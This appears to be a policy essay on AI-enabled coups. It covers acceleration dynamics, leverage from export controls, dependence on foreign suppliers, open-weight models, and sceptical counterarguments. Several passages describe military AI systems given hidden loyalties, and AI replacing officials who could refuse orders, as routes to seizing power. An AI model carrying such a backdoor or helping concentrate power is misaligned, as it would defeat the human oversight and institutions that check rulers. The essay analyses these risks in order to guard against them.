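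*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could become a large one. If two countries grow exponentially along the same path, one a year behind the other, the ratio of their capacities stays the same. If their growth rates keep rising, the ratio increases. Suppose each country's capacity is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is the date at which its curve would become infinite. Ten years before the leader reaches its T, it has 10 per cent more capacity than the follower. One year before, it has twice as much, and about five weeks before, eleven times as much.

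No economy can follow that curve all the way, and the argument holds only if the acceleration lasts long enough to make the lead decisive. Other nuclear powers would also have time to react, and might attack the data centres or threaten war before the lead became too great. Davidson and colleagues themselves say that if the plotters controlled only one state, outsiders could still stop them from making their rule permanent. The claim therefore concerns what might follow a coup if one country had a very large lead, and is not a forecast for every coup in Washington.

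Outsiders could probably help the frontier state only before a coup. Davidson and colleagues want the legislature, the courts and, ideally, allied nations to oversee any centralised government AI project. They also suggest an international agreement like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against others without each other's consent. That precedent is not very encouraging, because Congress restricted nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948, when it had little to offer in return.

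Current American testing gives allies no such role. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let government agencies test models for 30 days before release. Those agencies are part of the executive branch, and the president who heads it is one of the people such checks would need to restrain. Companies also use their models internally before release, so a test tied to release could come too late to catch misuse inside the company.

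### Allies that depend on foreign AI

Dependent allies differ because a foreign supplier could punish their plotters. Most governments already rely on cloud companies subject to American law, according to Just Security. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* describes a similar dependence in armed forces, which are adopting AI quickly while foreign companies control much of the hardware, software and data they need.

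Washington can use licensing rules to restrict access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence to use these chips if they supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule, in force since 19 November, also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned buyers.

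The US government says the rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is meant to stop customers from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. The rule has nothing to do with coups, but Washington could use the same powers against a junta. After the army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, the Commerce Department moved the country to a more restricted export group within about five weeks. Under the new rule, countries in that group need licences for advanced chips. But an American-owned data centre in Malaysia could keep buying chips after a coup there unless Washington changed the exemption that allows this.

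The United States could use the same power to bring down an elected government. A future administration could treat a country as Washington treated Allende's Chile, by withdrawing AI services from its civilian ministries while leaving the army's systems running. Officers would see which side Washington preferred without any American talking to them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns more generally that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes a country's political system to decisions made elsewhere.

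Dependence on the same supplier also links the risks of different countries. Suppose twenty allies each have an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a coup in a given year. The chance that all twenty have one in the same year is practically zero. But if they all use military systems from one supplier, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone has given those systems a hidden loyalty and will use it that year, the chance that all twenty are in danger at once is also 0.1 per cent. This shared risk would not show up in a past record of separate national coups.

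Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies obtain AI from several independent providers. Using two American companies would give an ally some protection against a disloyal supplier, but not against the American government, which could restrict both. Brookings advises middle powers to build enough capacity to have a choice, without trying to make everything themselves or giving up useful partnerships. Chatham House argues that middle powers are stronger together, at least in cybersecurity. They could, for example, share a reserve of computing power to keep parliaments, courts and emergency services running if a foreign supplier withdrew. This would make it harder to blackmail an elected government, but it would also make it harder for other countries to punish plotters who captured the reserve.

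### Countries with their own or open-weight systems

A cut-off would have the least effect on China, which makes its own chips and models, and on governments that have downloaded open-weight models. Anyone can run and modify these models, the best of which are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips have started to run popular models, so a junta could eventually do without American suppliers.

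China would have trouble replacing a regime's American AI chips on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production in 2028 would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. A regime that lost its American chips would be competing with Chinese companies for scarce Chinese ones. But a junta might need far less computing power to run an existing model for its police and ministries than a company needs to train a new one.

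Open-weight models affect the three dangers differently. They make it harder for a small group to monopolise powerful AI, because the opposition, the courts and journalists can use similar systems. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI gives rulers greater scale, speed and efficiency but also helps citizens organise and expose corruption. However, a government can modify an open-weight model to obey one person, and no foreign company can then withdraw it. Open-weight models may lag the best closed models by a few months, but that would not help much if they were already good enough to replace officials who might refuse orders.

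### Reasons to doubt the argument

No AI-enabled coup has occurred. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all three dangers depended on AI much more advanced than what existed then, and they focus on systems better than top human experts. AI systems with open or hidden loyalties would also have to be in use throughout armies or governments. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* puts the likelihood at about 10 per cent over thirty years. If that refers to a single country such as the United States, it amounts to about 0.35 per cent a year, or five times the illustrative historical rate for a rich democracy. This estimate is a judgement, since there are no past cases to calculate it from.

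Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. On this view, even after a capable system existed, an army would have to buy the equipment, test it, rewrite its rules and retrain its officers before handing over its weapons, and each step would give other people a chance to object.

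Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents had written. This is some reason to doubt that AI could soon plan and manage a seizure of power, which is a very open-ended task. It is less reassuring about hacking, because a system can easily check whether an attack has worked.

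Davidson and colleagues reasonably reply that war or the fear of war could make slow-moving armies automate faster. They also point out that plotters would not need a fully automated army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions. But plotters would have to trust machines that nobody had used in a coup before, and a failure at the wrong moment could send them to prison. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, although it is often presented as making repression cheaper and more precise.

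A coup may also be the wrong thing to worry about. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a gradual consolidation of power as more plausible. A leader could automate one ministry at a time, giving a legal reason each time, and there might never be a day on which foreign governments clearly had to act. Hungary's experience suggests that those governments would respond slowly and disagree about what was happening. The payoff formula would then be of little use, because it assumes a single decision that outsiders can punish.

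Leaders could misuse the fear of AI-enabled coups. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* imagines them citing the risk to justify putting their allies in charge of AI companies or racing harder against China. The risk is still real, but the potential for misuse is a good reason to give oversight to several institutions rather than the president alone.

### What would show who is right

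The earliest evidence for Davidson and colleagues' argument would come from military procurement. The argument would look much stronger if major armies began replacing combat units with AI systems that took orders from one office and that no second official could stop. It would also look stronger if auditors found a hidden loyalty in a system that a government was already using, or if a government kept running normally through a general strike because AI was doing the strikers' work.

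The view of Kapoor and colleagues would look right if highly capable AI had been available for years and armies still needed human crews and commanders who could refuse orders. A self-coup could also support it if the leader had excellent AI but failed because judges, officials and soldiers would not obey. A long period without coups would be weaker evidence, since rich democracies rarely had them anyway.

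We would learn more about outside pressure from a fairly ordinary coup in a country that relies on foreign AI. The supplier might cut off the army's systems within hours, and the plotters might give up or start negotiating. If the junta instead switched to downloaded models within a few weeks, or if the supplier kept providing service to protect its own business, officers in other dependent countries would have little reason to fear a cut-off.
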